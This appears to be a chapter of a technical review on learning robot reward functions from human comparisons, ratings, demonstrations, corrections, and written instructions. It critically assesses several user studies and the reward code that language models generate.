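A better display can't help much if the available clips don't reveal what the person cares about. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), short for counterfactual reasoning and environment design, therefore generates new clips in new environments.

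CRED assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the length of a delivery robot's route and how much of it crosses asphalt. The software keeps track of how probable different sets of weights are, given the answers so far. To produce a question, it goes through these steps:

1. It draws many sets of weights from the probable ones and keeps a few that differ strongly.
2. For each set, it works out how the robot would behave if those weights were the true ones. This is the counterfactual part.
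3. It calculates how much a person's choice between each two of these behaviours would reduce its uncertainty about the weights, and keeps the best pair.
4. It repeats steps 1 to 3 in other simulated environments, using the results so far to guess which one to try next, and finally asks about the best pair it has found.

Suppose the robot can take a short route of 4 blocks or a detour of 6, and two reward functions, A and B, are equally likely. Both give −1 per block, but A gives a further −2 for each block of asphalt. If both routes are paved with stone, the short route scores 2 higher under either reward. A person would choose it with probability 0.88 in both cases, so the answer gives no evidence about whether asphalt is penalized.

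The software then changes the short route to asphalt. Under A, the short route's return falls to −12, against −6 for the detour, so the person would almost certainly choose the detour. Under B, they would still choose the short route with probability 0.88. One answer now provides, on average, about 0.71 of the 1 bit needed to decide between two equally likely rewards, which is more than any choice of clips on the original map could provide.

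Tung and colleagues tested CRED with 25 people from a university campus. In one task, a robot arm carried coffee across a table and had to avoid passing over electronics. In the other, a delivery robot had to avoid crossing asphalt roads. For each task, participants answered six questions with CRED and six with each of two alternative methods. One alternative showed random behaviour in randomly varied environments. The other stayed in one environment and showed behaviour based on the software's current best guess of the participant's preferences, with some random variation.

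| Median result | CRED | Random behaviour | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true reward, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the true reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Workload (lower is lighter) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED's advantage in accuracy was statistically significant except against random behaviour in the tabletop task (0.97 versus 0.75). The best-guess method's results varied widely in that task, with the middle half of its correlations spanning a range of 0.88, compared with 0.01 for CRED.

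The delivery task shows why researchers need real people for such tests. Random behaviour in random environments was the only alternative that CRED failed to beat with simulated users, but it did clearly worse than CRED with real users. Tung and colleagues point out that the random routes didn't have to reach the destination, which made them varied but hard for people to interpret. The simulation and the calculation of information gain both assume that users can read the features of any route without effort.

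The lower correlations in the delivery task may also stem from the instructions. Participants learned that grass was allowed but might be less energy efficient. The researchers translated this into a weight of −2 for grass, compared with −5 for asphalt and −0.1 for paving. A participant who took "less energy efficient" to mean a minor drawback would have followed the instructions and still lowered the correlation.

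### Asking people to answer as the software assumes

Software that learns from comparisons usually assumes that people judge a clip by its partial return (the reward collected within it) or by its regret (the shortfall from the best possible behaviour). *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, tests whether people can learn to judge clips the way the software assumes, rather than looking for the assumption that fits people best.

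Participants judged clips from the delivery-van task that Knox and colleagues had used. The researchers tried three ways of influencing the answers:

- Display: they showed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, without telling participants to use the number.
- Training: they taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities and had them practise with feedback.
- Wording: they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

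| Change | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different task | 10 | Yes | No |
| Wording | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

Displaying the numbers is only a proof of concept, because the software needs to know the true reward to calculate them. Training is more practical, but learning to calculate regret for the van and then the rules of a new spaceship task may have been too much for participants. Those trained on regret reported more difficulty concentrating than those trained on partial return. Regret training also had less room to improve answers, because people already tended to judge by regret without training. In the spaceship task, the untrained group's answers fitted regret better than the trained group's answers fitted partial return.

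The wording of the question is the easiest thing to change, but the effects are hard to predict. In another version of the van task, tunnels sent the van to a random place. The researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that they would judge each clip by the reward it collected and the place it reached, including the effects of luck. Instead, their answers moved significantly closer to regret, which ignores luck. The question about decision-making, which was meant to bring out regret, had no significant effect.

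These results are less certain than the p-values suggest because the groups were small. In the training and wording experiments, the statistical tests counted each answer as a separate observation, so ten participants with 50 answers each became 500 observations. One participant with unusual habits could noticeably affect the result.

Many recruits also failed the comprehension checks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed 19 of 49 people from the first training experiment and 33 of 60 from the wording experiment. In the first training experiment, they removed nine of the 19 recruits in the untrained group but only one of the 11 who had learned about regret. Learning about regret may have helped people understand the task, but the people left in the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

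### Does this remove error or replace the person's standard?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues maintain that their methods don't change people's underlying reward, only how they turn it into answers. The claim is reasonable. "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous, and someone who judges one pair by its immediate results and the next by the quality of the driving gives the software contradictory evidence. Settling on one reading removes the contradiction without changing what the person wants. Both quantities also come from the same reward, so a person can calculate either without giving up their objective.

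The experiments can't confirm that the underlying reward stays the same, though, because the researchers gave everyone the reward in advance, down to the cost of each type of road, and had no way to observe any other standard. They also removed participants who ever preferred a clip that ended in hitting a sheep to one that didn't. This is a sensible attention check when the rules are fixed, but in a study of what people themselves want, it could remove the people who disagree with the researchers.

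Each method also carries a different risk outside the experiment. A displayed number has to be computed from someone's reward function, and people who rely on the number will reproduce that function's mistakes. Training people in arithmetic works when every outcome has a numeric value, but someone who wants a robot to move considerately has no such values to add up. Asking about "immediate outcomes" directs people to leave out the future even if they care about it, which is harmless only if the software accounts for the omission.

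Answers that fit a preference model better don't necessarily produce a better reward. Training people on partial return made their answers fit that model much better, but the rewards learned from those answers led to near-optimal driving less often than rewards learned from untrained people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a unique reward from partial returns. Training people on regret improved the learned rewards.

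Researchers could test whether a method distorts people's standards by letting participants bring their own objectives. They would train one agent on the answers participants gave with the method and another on the answers they gave without it, then ask participants which agent they preferred. If participants preferred the agents trained on their uninfluenced answers, the gain in consistency would not have justified the distortion.

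### Learning from ordered ratings

People can also rate clips one at a time, which lets them say that two clips are both bad. But a rating such as "good" doesn't correspond to a fixed return. An earlier method by White and colleagues divides the range of possible returns into sections, one per rating, and pushes the predicted return of each clip towards the middle of the section for its rating. Two clips that a person calls "average" therefore get nearly the same predicted return, even if one is much better than the other.

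*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, by Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, presents a method called R4 that uses only the order of the ratings. At each training step, the software takes one clip from every rating class, predicts their returns and ranks them from 0 upward. It then compares the ranks with the ratings:

loss = average of (predicted rank − rating)²

Suppose three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, but the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67, and training changes the model until the first clip outranks the third.

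As with the counts of agreements in TAC, a learning algorithm can't improve ordinary ranks step by step, so R4 uses soft ranks, which change gradually. For predicted returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, while the soft ranks might be 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

If the ratings contain no errors, R4 accepts every reward that puts higher-rated clips above lower-rated ones, and no others. With random errors, the average loss for a clip is

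(predicted rank − average rating)² + variance of the ratings

Training moves the reward model's rank for a clip towards the clip's average rating, because the model can't affect the variance of the ratings. Suppose 30% of the ratings for a clip that deserves a 2 are 1s, and 30% of the ratings for a clip that deserves a 1 are 2s. The averages are 1.7 and 1.3, so the clips are still in the right order. A bias that reversed the averages would also reverse the learned order.

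#### Eight people and their scales

Eight people rated clips of Hopper, Reacher (a robot arm that has to touch a target), or both. They chose how many classes to use, could skip clips they were unsure about, and could add a lower class if they saw a clip worse than their current worst. Each ended up with 4 to 12 classes.

The researchers used 100 ratings per person and task, and trained agents with both R4 and the older method.

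| Average return | R4 | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher (closer to 0 is better) | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Hopper (higher is better) | 1,410 | 724 |

Both differences were statistically significant. In Reacher, R4 also did nearly as well with human ratings as with ratings simulated from the true reward, so the variation in people's rating scales did little harm.

Some people put only one clip in one of their classes. R4 takes a clip from every class at each step, so it uses that clip every time, and one careless rating can have a large influence.

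Participants reported a light workload, averaging 2.05 out of 7, though the first three never received the questionnaire. The study supports the claim that rating is manageable, but not that it is easier than comparing, because nobody tried comparisons.

People often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns, which a simulated rater would seldom do. The researchers see this as a sign that human feedback captures preferences that the true reward leaves out. However, participants rating Reacher clips were told to prefer slow, controlled movements, and to rank staying near the target highest, reaching it several times next, and reaching it once and leaving lowest. Two clips with the same return could easily differ on these points, so some participants who rated them differently may have been following the researchers' standards rather than revealing their own.

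### When people contradict the ground truth

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that starts from a rough hand-written reward and learns a correction from people's comparisons. Five volunteers gave 400 answers about a robot arm opening a window. The interface showed each clip's true return above the video, as a tiebreaker for unclear cases.

In the comparisons that Cao and colleagues use as illustrations, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return, even though they could see the returns. The researchers explain that behaviour with a high return can look clumsy or roundabout. This is plausible because the ground-truth reward depends only on how far the window has opened and how close the gripper is to the handle, not on how gracefully it moves. But the researchers don't report how often such disagreements occurred, and the illustrations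 are probably not a random sample.

Other researchers treat disagreement as error. Kompatscher and colleagues count every departure from the true reward as a mistake, and Tung and colleagues suggest that a few outliers in the tabletop task may not have followed the instructions. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's answers contradicted the ground truth in 60% and 55% of pairs in two datasets about a robot hand handling a pen. It describes these answers as exceptionally noisy and, as support, reports that when random errors were added to the answers for another task, all the methods did worse as the error rate approached 50%.

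That test shows the effect random errors would have, but not that the human answers were random. Random answers would contradict the ground truth only about half the time. If the datasets are large enough to rule out chance, a 60% contradiction rate means that people were consistently using some other standard, or that something went wrong in recording the answers or calculating the returns.

Whether the ground-truth reward is a fair standard depends on what the researchers asked labellers to do, since a person can't satisfy both the instructions and the reward where they diverge. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) defends using the ground truth by arguing that the labellers' instructions closely matched the reward. For the hopping robot, for example, both favoured speed and stability.

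#### Telling the explanations apart

Repeating some questions is a good start. *PrefMoE* (2026) points out that the same annotator may judge an identical pair differently on another occasion. Random error produces such changes, so their frequency limits how much error can be random. An annotator who makes only random errors, and is at least as accurate as chance on every pair, will change their answer on repeated pairs at least as often as they contradict the ground truth.

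Suppose a person contradicts the ground truth on 12.8% of pairs, the rate for single pairs in the Hopper study. If they also change 20% of their answers when asked again, random error could explain all of the contradictions. If they change only 2%, most of the contradictions must be stable. Researchers would have to space the repetitions out, since people may repeat answers they remember.

Even a stable disagreement doesn't prove that the reward omits something people value. The person may be making the same perceptual mistake each time, like the people who thought a robot hand had gripped an object when the hand was only between the object and the camera. Showing the scene from a second angle would change their answer, but not the answer of someone who dislikes clumsy movement.

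The person may also be judging the clip by something other than its return. A gripper that rests beside a half-open window collects reward at every step, while one that approaches from across the table collects much less. A volunteer who judges by regret might prefer the approaching gripper, even though they want what the ground-truth reward describes. This mismatch is especially likely when clips are short and start from different positions.

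*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) shows that people can also prefer the wrong clip because they misjudge what the agent can do. Suppose a safe route has a reward of 5, and a risky one has a reward of 10 if the robot gets through and −50 if it falls. The risky route's average reward is 9.4 for a robot that falls 1% of the time, but −2 for one that falls 20% of the time. Two people with identical values will disagree if one of them underestimates how often the robot falls enough to prefer the risky route. Telling both the actual rate should make their answers more similar.

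If a disagreement remains after all of this, the most likely remaining explanation is that the ground truth leaves something out. Researchers can then look for a feature, such as jerky movement, that predicts which clips people mark down, and have people judge agents trained with and without it. Cao and colleagues measured only how often the robot opened the window. Their method did better than PEBBLE on that measure, but it counts clumsy and graceful successes equally, so the result doesn't show whether the volunteers got the kind of movement they preferred.

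## User studies of demonstrations and corrections

The software chooses how the two clips in a comparison differ, but what a demonstration shows depends on the scene and on what the person was paying attention to. The movement therefore may not show everything the person wants. Corrections have a similar problem, because one push on a robot's arm changes many things at once.

### What a demonstration leaves open

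Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, include a small task with two features. A robot crosses a five-by-five grid and should stay close to its goal and far from an obstacle. Suppose the reward for each step is

−(distance to the goal) + b × (distance to the obstacle)

and the software has to learn b from demonstrations. A person can take one of two routes. Added up over all steps, the distance to the goal is 10 on the first route and 12 on the second, while the distance to the obstacle happens to be 20 on both. The first route is therefore better by 2 whatever b is, and even a thousand demonstrations would reveal nothing about b.

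Changing the scene helps, as it does with CRED's questions. Suppose the obstacle moves so that the first route's total distance from it is 14, while the second's is still 20. At β = 1, someone with b = 0 still takes the first route with probability 0.88, but someone with b = 1 takes the second with probability 0.98.

A feature that stays constant across demonstrations is uninformative only if it had to stay constant. If a person could have passed right beside an obstacle but kept well away from it in every demonstration, that suggests they cared about their distance from it.

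People can also neglect a feature that they do care about. Someone who guides a robot's arm across a table with a cup of coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and let the distance to a laptop vary. Merker and colleagues describe this by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(the sum of βᵢ × wᵢ × φᵢ over all features)

Here φᵢ is the total of feature i along the trajectory, wᵢ is its weight in the reward, and βᵢ is how reliably the person attends to it. The demonstrations depend only on the product βᵢwᵢ. A product near 0 could mean the person doesn't care about the laptop or that they weren't thinking about it, and more demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases.

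### Measuring how reliable people are

Researchers can measure β directly if they know what the person is trying to do. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, therefore told seven participants which reward to pursue. Participants steered a dot across a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles. The screen showed what each colour was worth, and reaching the far corner earned 250. Each participant gave 25 demonstrations and then 25 comparisons, with five of each for each of five rewards.

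The researchers made the demonstrations hard on purpose. The grid ran at six steps per second, and the dot kept moving in its last direction if a participant didn't press a key in time. In the comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour.

The software estimates β by finding the value that makes a person's answers most probable under the known reward. Suppose one path's return is 2 higher than another's. If a participant picks the better path in 73% of such comparisons, the best-fitting β is 0.5, and if they pick it in 98%, it is about 1.9. For a demonstration, the software treats each step as a choice among the available moves and takes into account the rewards that each move makes reachable later.

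Ghosal and colleagues fitted β on four of the rewards and had the software infer the fifth from five answers. They measured how much an agent following the inferred reward lost compared with one following the true reward. For demonstrations, the fitted β led to significantly smaller losses than the common default of β = 1 (p = 0.02). For comparisons, the difference was not significant (p = 0.34), because participants answered almost perfectly, so the exact β mattered little. The benefit was especially large when the software could choose between asking for a demonstration and asking for a comparison (p = 0.0001).

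The study shows that β can differ between kinds of feedback. It doesn't show that demonstrations are generally less reliable than comparisons, because the demonstration interface was hard by design and the comparison interface was easy. Everyone also gave their demonstrations first, so practice may have improved their comparisons. The 35 trials came from only seven people.

#### Guessing β too high or too low

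Overestimating β is usually worse than underestimating it, because the software then gives too much weight to participants' slips. If a hurried participant takes a path worth 2 less than the best one, the probability of that slip under the true reward is at most 0.37 when β = 0.5 and at most 0.00005 when β = 5. Underestimating β makes the software learn too little from each answer, but collecting more answers can partly make up for this. In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that underestimates hardly affected the agent's behaviour, although they made the estimated reward values less accurate.

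Underestimating β does more harm when the software also chooses what to ask. If it uses β = 1 for every type of feedback, it may keep requesting demonstrations from someone who gives poor ones but would answer comparisons almost perfectly.

Comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations even if a person is equally unreliable at both. A careless demonstrator can take any of many paths, most of which reveal little, whereas a comparison can offer just two paths that test something specific. The common advice to start with demonstrations and fine-tune with comparisons, which Jeon and colleagues' simulations support, therefore depends on people being fairly good at demonstrating.

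In ordinary use, nobody can calibrate β by assigning the person a reward to pursue before asking what they really want. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that estimating β without this calibration phase remains an open problem.

### Explaining what the demonstrations missed

A single β for all demonstrations doesn't show which part of them to distrust. Merker and colleagues' system estimates which part from how much each feature varies across demonstrations. If the cup stays upright every time but its distance from the laptop ranges from 10 to 60 centimetres, the person was probably paying attention to the cup's angle and not to its distance from the laptop.

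Some features naturally vary more than others, so the system needs a baseline for each. It simulates demonstrators who pursue a feature and others who ignore it, records the typical variation in both cases, and then finds the set of neglected features that best explains the real demonstrations. The system also uses a language model to estimate which features people are likely to care about, so that it doesn't query them about irrelevant ones, such as the distance to a fork.

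The system then names the neglected feature in a fixed sentence and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns the reward, it relies mainly on the new demonstrations for that feature and on the original ones for everything else.

This method works best for inattention. If the scene prevents a feature from varying, as in the first grid example, the method can't distinguish simulated demonstrators who pursue that feature from those who ignore it.

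#### Twelve people and a mug

For the user study, 12 participants physically guided a robot arm to show it how to carry a mug across a table. The researchers told them that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and from people. All participants gave demonstrations in three conditions, with the order balanced across them:

- Unguided: the experimenter simply asked for a demonstration.
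- Rollout: the robot first performed the task using the reward it had learned so far.
- Explanation: the experimenter read out a sentence naming the feature that the robot was uncertain about.

In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations to fix a neglected distance to people and three for a neglected distance to the laptop. The software added these to a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and learned a new reward. The researchers scored this reward by averaging the true reward of the 20 trajectories it ranked highest, on a scale where 1 is the whole range of true rewards in the test set.

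| | Unguided | Rollout | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Participants who liked it best | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Only demonstrations given after an explanation improved the reward, and their advantage over both alternatives was statistically significant. But the improvement was only about 2% of the range, and it depended on how the software weighted the demonstrations. In the explanation condition, the software counted the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about the named feature, while in the other two it gave all features equal weight. The differences were no longer significant when the researchers used the feature-focused weighting in all three conditions. When they removed it from the explanation condition, the score there fell by 0.017, much as in the other two.

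Merker and colleagues argue that the special weighting is justified only after an explanation, because otherwise the software has no information about what the person was asked to focus on. That is reasonable, and it means the study tests the explanation and the weighting together. The study is therefore much weaker evidence that explanations lead people to give better demonstrations.

The demonstrations changed, but not quite as intended. Participants nearly always reported emphasising the named feature after an explanation, but after watching the robot they often misjudged what it had got wrong. Even with an explanation, they kept the mug on average only slightly further from the named person or laptop than in the other conditions. The spread between participants changed more. In the task about distance to people, the standard deviation rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099 with an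 explanation.

Merker and colleagues attribute the disagreement between participants' demonstrations to ambiguous wording. Participants read "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop" either as a request to show a safe working distance or as a request to stay as far away as possible. A system that pooled their demonstrations could wrongly infer that they did not care about the distance.

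The study also couldn't test the hardest part of the problem, which is telling whether someone neglected a feature or doesn't care about it. The researchers had told participants that all four objectives mattered, and the explanations always named the right feature. For practical use, Merker and colleagues suggest asking people whether a feature matters before asking them to demonstrate it.

### Asking a question instead of requesting another demonstration

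Someone who struggled to demonstrate a feature the first time may struggle again. A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), therefore uses comparisons to get the missing information. The software starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the reward's weights. Like CRED, it then picks the pair of clips whose comparison should most reduce its uncertainty about those weights.

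The usual prior comes from the demonstrations, including their mistakes. If the demonstrator ignored the distance to people, the prior may assign fairly high probability to a wrong weight for that feature, and the software then uses its first questions to correct the error. The informed prior keeps the information from the demonstrations about features the person attended to, discards it for neglected features, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights close to 0. Nearly all the uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the software picks clips that differ in those.

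The second change is an explanation that names the neglected feature, with a request to focus on it when comparing the clips. The software then interprets the answer as if the person had considered only that feature.

The 2 × 2 user study compared the usual prior with the informed prior, each with and without an explanation. All 12 participants tried all four combinations. In each, they answered ten questions about a neglected distance to the laptop and ten about a neglected distance to people. They watched simulated clips, partly because a real robot can't safely act out the bad options.

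Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, by about the same amount when used alone. Together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002 for the interaction). This makes sense, because a pair of clips that differ mainly in distance from the laptop is most useful when the person judges them by that distance.

| | Workload (0 to 100) | Average rank (1 is best) |
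|---|---|---|
| Usual prior | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed prior | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Usual prior with explanation | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Informed prior with explanation | 17.2 | 2.08 |

Explanations also lowered the workload and made the questions easier to answer. The informed prior did neither, which is unsurprising since participants couldn't see it. The differences in rank were not significant.

These gains depend on correctly identifying the feature that the demonstrator neglected. The participants gave no demonstrations. The starting data came from a simulated demonstrator that completely ignored one feature, and the researchers told the software which one. A real system has to work this out itself and will sometimes be wrong. If it mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discards good information.

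An explanation also narrows what people can express. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing them personally. Judging clips by a single feature shows whether more or less of it is better, but not how much extra mug tilt is acceptable for another ten centimetres of distance from the laptop. In simulations with one neglected feature, the reward learned from explained questions improved at first and then got worse, because the answers contained no information about such trade-offs. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the instructions as the neglected feature becomes clearer, but have not tested this.

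#### Clicking or lifting

Merker and colleagues also compared the effort of answering these questions with the effort of demonstrating after an explanation, which they had measured in the earlier study. On a scale from 0 to 100, physical demand averaged 3.8 for questions and 31.7 for demonstrations, a significant difference. Overall workload averaged 17.4 for questions and 24.2 for demonstrations, which was not a significant difference. Without physical demand, the workload averages were 20.1 and 22.7.

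This comparison is between two separate groups of 12 people, one that clicked on simulated clips and one that moved a real robot arm by hand. The groups also differed in average age (24 and 28) and workload, with ten questions per task in one study and three demonstrations in the other. It is safe to conclude that clicking is physically easier than guiding an arm. Nobody has tested both methods on the same people, so it is unknown whether questions produce a better reward for the same total effort.

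### Turning corrections into preferences

A person who corrects a robot decides when to stop it and what it should do instead. Most methods use only the second decision, but Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) use both in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*. They analysed 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and put down objects.

If someone stops the robot arm after four seconds and moves it somewhere else, the software can record one preference for the whole new path over the rest of the robot's plan, much as Larian and colleagues do. It can also match the two paths at 30 points and record a preference at each.

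Learning from when a person steps in requires a further assumption, and Wang and Fitzgerald tried two. The first is that the robot's behaviour looked steadily worse until the person stepped in, so each moment is preferable to the next. With ten recorded steps per second, stepping in at step 40 gives 39 such preferences. The second is that the behaviour improved up to some peak and then got worse, so the software also has to estimate when the peak was.

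As with comparisons between groups of clips, the 39 preferences come from a single decision, so they aren't independent. The assumption of a steady decline is also crude, because a robot may do well for three seconds and badly for one.

The researchers then trained networks that assign a value to each moment, and tested them on two tasks. The first was to infer where the person wanted the object to go. The score for this task measures how far the software's probabilities for the possible goals are from a target centred on the true goal, with 0 being perfect. The second was to predict how many seconds remained until the person stepped in. The table gives the results from the runs used to choose the models' settings.

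| Source of the preferences | Error in the goal | Error in timing (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Correction against plan, whole paths | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| Correction against plan, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 |
| Steady decline before the stop | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Rise and fall before the stop | 0.24 | 1.11 |

The point-by-point correction was best for finding the goal, and the steady decline was best for predicting the stop. The moments before the stop, without the correction itself, were enough to infer the goal fairly well. A model that combined the two best sources did well on both tests, including with people whose corrections it had never seen. But it was not significantly better than the point-by-point model at finding the goal or the steady-decline model at predicting the stop. So timing is mainly useful here for anticipating corrections. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026),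 an earlier study by the same group, found that timing could improve goal inference over a method that used only spatial information.

Wang and Fitzgerald did not train a robot on the learned values in either test, so they leave open whether such a robot would need fewer corrections, which is the purpose of learning from corrections. The researchers also supplied the true goal in the examples the software learned from, and the software used the true goal in its timing predictions.

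### When the robot lacks the right feature

All of these methods assume that the reward depends on features the software already has. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when this assumption is false. In one example, a person pushes a robot's arm to keep a cup upright, but the only feature the robot can learn about is its hand's distance from the table. The push also changes this distance, so the robot infers that the person cares about it, and its movement becomes erratic as the pushes continue.

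Their remedy is to estimate β separately for each correction. The software calculates the least effort that would have changed the known features as much as the actual push did, and sets

β ∝ 1 / (effort of the actual push − least effort needed)

If the actual effort was 5 and 4.5 would have been enough, the result is 2, and the person was probably correcting the known feature. If an effort of 1 would have been enough, the result is 0.25, and the person probably wanted something else. In the second case, the robot changes its reward very little. It still doesn't learn to keep the cup upright, but it avoids learning something false.

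Bobu and colleagues tried the same idea on demonstrations from 12 people. When participants steered the arm around a laptop, which the robot had a feature for, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the right reward. When participants kept the cup away from their bodies, which the robot had no feature for, β was low for every reward the robot considered.

The warning failed when a known feature happened to change along with the missing one. From another starting position, some participants' paths avoided both the person's body and the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that these participants wanted to protect the laptop. Other participants passed close to the laptop, and their demonstrations again gave a low β. Varied starting positions therefore help expose a missing feature.

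A low β can also wrongly suggest that the robot lacks the right feature. When participants had to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favoured lowering it to table height at once. Each demonstration therefore looked like a poor attempt, even though the robot had the right feature. Only the 12 demonstrations together showed clearly that distance to the table mattered.

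In Ghosal and colleagues' study, a low β meant that people had made mistakes, because the researchers knew the reward and the software had every feature it needed. In someone's kitchen, a low β could equally mean that the software lacks a feature or defines one badly, and it would then be wrong to treat the person as unreliable.

*Asking Smarter Questions* used a badly defined feature in a test with a real robot arm carrying a knife. Distance to the stove was measured from the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass near the stove's edge and still get a good score.

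#### Moving the object instead of the robot

Once the software has detected a gap, a person has to teach it the new feature. In an established method, the person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from above the laptop to well away from it. A network then learns to output a number that decreases along that path. But the same movement also changes the arm's posture and its distance from the other objects on the table.

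Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose that the person should sometimes move the object instead of correcting the robot's path. The person changes the scene, rather than the software as in CRED. If a person slides the laptop away until the robot's path is acceptable, the robot's movement hasn't changed, so the laptop must be the reason the path was unacceptable before.

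In their test, a laptop stood next to a cup that the robot didn't need to avoid. When the arm moved away from both objects in the examples, every model learned to avoid the area around both. When only the laptop moved in the examples, one model learned a feature close to the true one. The others either marked too wide an area or failed to link the feature to the laptop. The successful model depended on hand-built measurements of each object's position relative to the robot's hand.

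Ngui and colleagues made all the examples themselves, so nobody yet knows whether other people would find it natural to correct a robot by rearranging the table. They plan a user study on when people choose each kind of correction.

Letting people name the feature may be simpler. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system that lets a person tell a robot not to spill coffee on a laptop. A language model then adds the distance to the laptop as a feature, broadens it to cover other electronics, and removes features that no longer seem relevant. The system still needs demonstrations to set the weights. The language model broadens the feature based on what it infers about the person's reason, and if the laptop is the only electronic device on the table, no demonstration there can show whether that inference is right.

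## Specifying rewards through written instructions and dialogue

Most people would find it easier to tell a robot to keep away from a stool while carrying an egg than to set the weights of a reward function. A language model can turn such an instruction into a reward function, but it has to fill in whatever the instruction leaves out.

### From a sentence to a reward

A language model can write the reward as computer code. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-4o the written instruction, a description of the task, and excerpts from the simulator's code that show which variables exist. GPT-4o writes eight candidate programs. Software discards any that don't run or that use variables the simulator doesn't have, trains agents on the rest, and keeps the agents that still complete the task.

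The other approach is to use the language model itself as the reward model. It reads a text description of what the agent did and judges whether this fits the person's wishes. It can apply criteria that are hard to program, but training can require millions of judgements. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) warn in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* that this can be prohibitively expensive, and describe code as cheaper but less flexible.

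Code can refer only to what the simulator records, and meaning can get lost as a result. In one of Qian and colleagues' tasks, a household robot carries two apples and two eggs from a table to a sink. The instruction is to alternate between apples and eggs, and to avoid a stool while fetching or carrying an egg. One generated program works like this:

```
if either egg is not yet in the sink and the stool is closer than 1.5:
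    add −2
if the action is "pick up" or "put down":
    last item = apple if any apple is in the sink, otherwise egg
    if the other kind of item is still on the table:
        add +5
```

The simulator doesn't record which item the robot delivered last, so the program guesses from what is in the sink. It always guesses "egg" until an apple arrives there. The robot can therefore deliver both eggs in a row and still collect the alternation bonus each time it picks one up or puts one down. The stool penalty is too broad, because it applies even when the robot is carrying an apple. Other generated programs made the penalty too narrow by applying it only when the robot picked up or put down an item, which gave it no incentive to avoid the stool on the way.

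The program runs without errors and its comments describe the right intention, so a quick reading might not reveal the fault. The language model also supplied the numbers. The instruction didn't specify how near is too near or how long a detour is worth making.

### Specifying how a task is done

Qian and colleagues attribute these failures to the form of the reward. An ordinary reward function depends only on the state and the action, whereas alternating depends on the previous delivery and the stool rule depends on what the robot is about to do. They therefore divide the task into subtasks, such as "pick up an egg", and have the language model write two rewards:

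high-level reward = R_H(previous subtask, state, next subtask)

low-level reward = R_L(state, current subtask, action)

The high-level reward scores the choice of what to do next, and the low-level reward scores how the robot does it. Checking for alternation now takes one comparison, and the stool penalty can apply only during subtasks that involve eggs. An ordinary reward could do the same if the state recorded the last delivery and the current subtask, so the benefit comes from making this information available.

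The table shows how many of the agents that completed the task also followed the instructions perfectly.

| Task | Instructions | Ordinary reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Finish delivering one kind of supply before starting another, and avoid danger zones while carrying | 12.5% | 69% |
| Household | Alternate apples and eggs, and avoid the stool when handling eggs | 0% | 62.5% |
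| Kitchen | Chop ingredients in a given order | 10% | 93% |

In the kitchen task, an ordinary reward could in principle express the instruction, but only one of the generated rewards did so correctly. The two-level form therefore also makes the code easier to get right.

These percentages leave out rewards whose agents failed the task. The 69% for the rescue task is 9 of 13 agents, although the language model had written 24 rewards. The comparison also helped the two-level method by stating the high-level and low-level instructions separately in its prompts, while the prompt for the ordinary reward combined them. Someone typing a single request would not have separated them.

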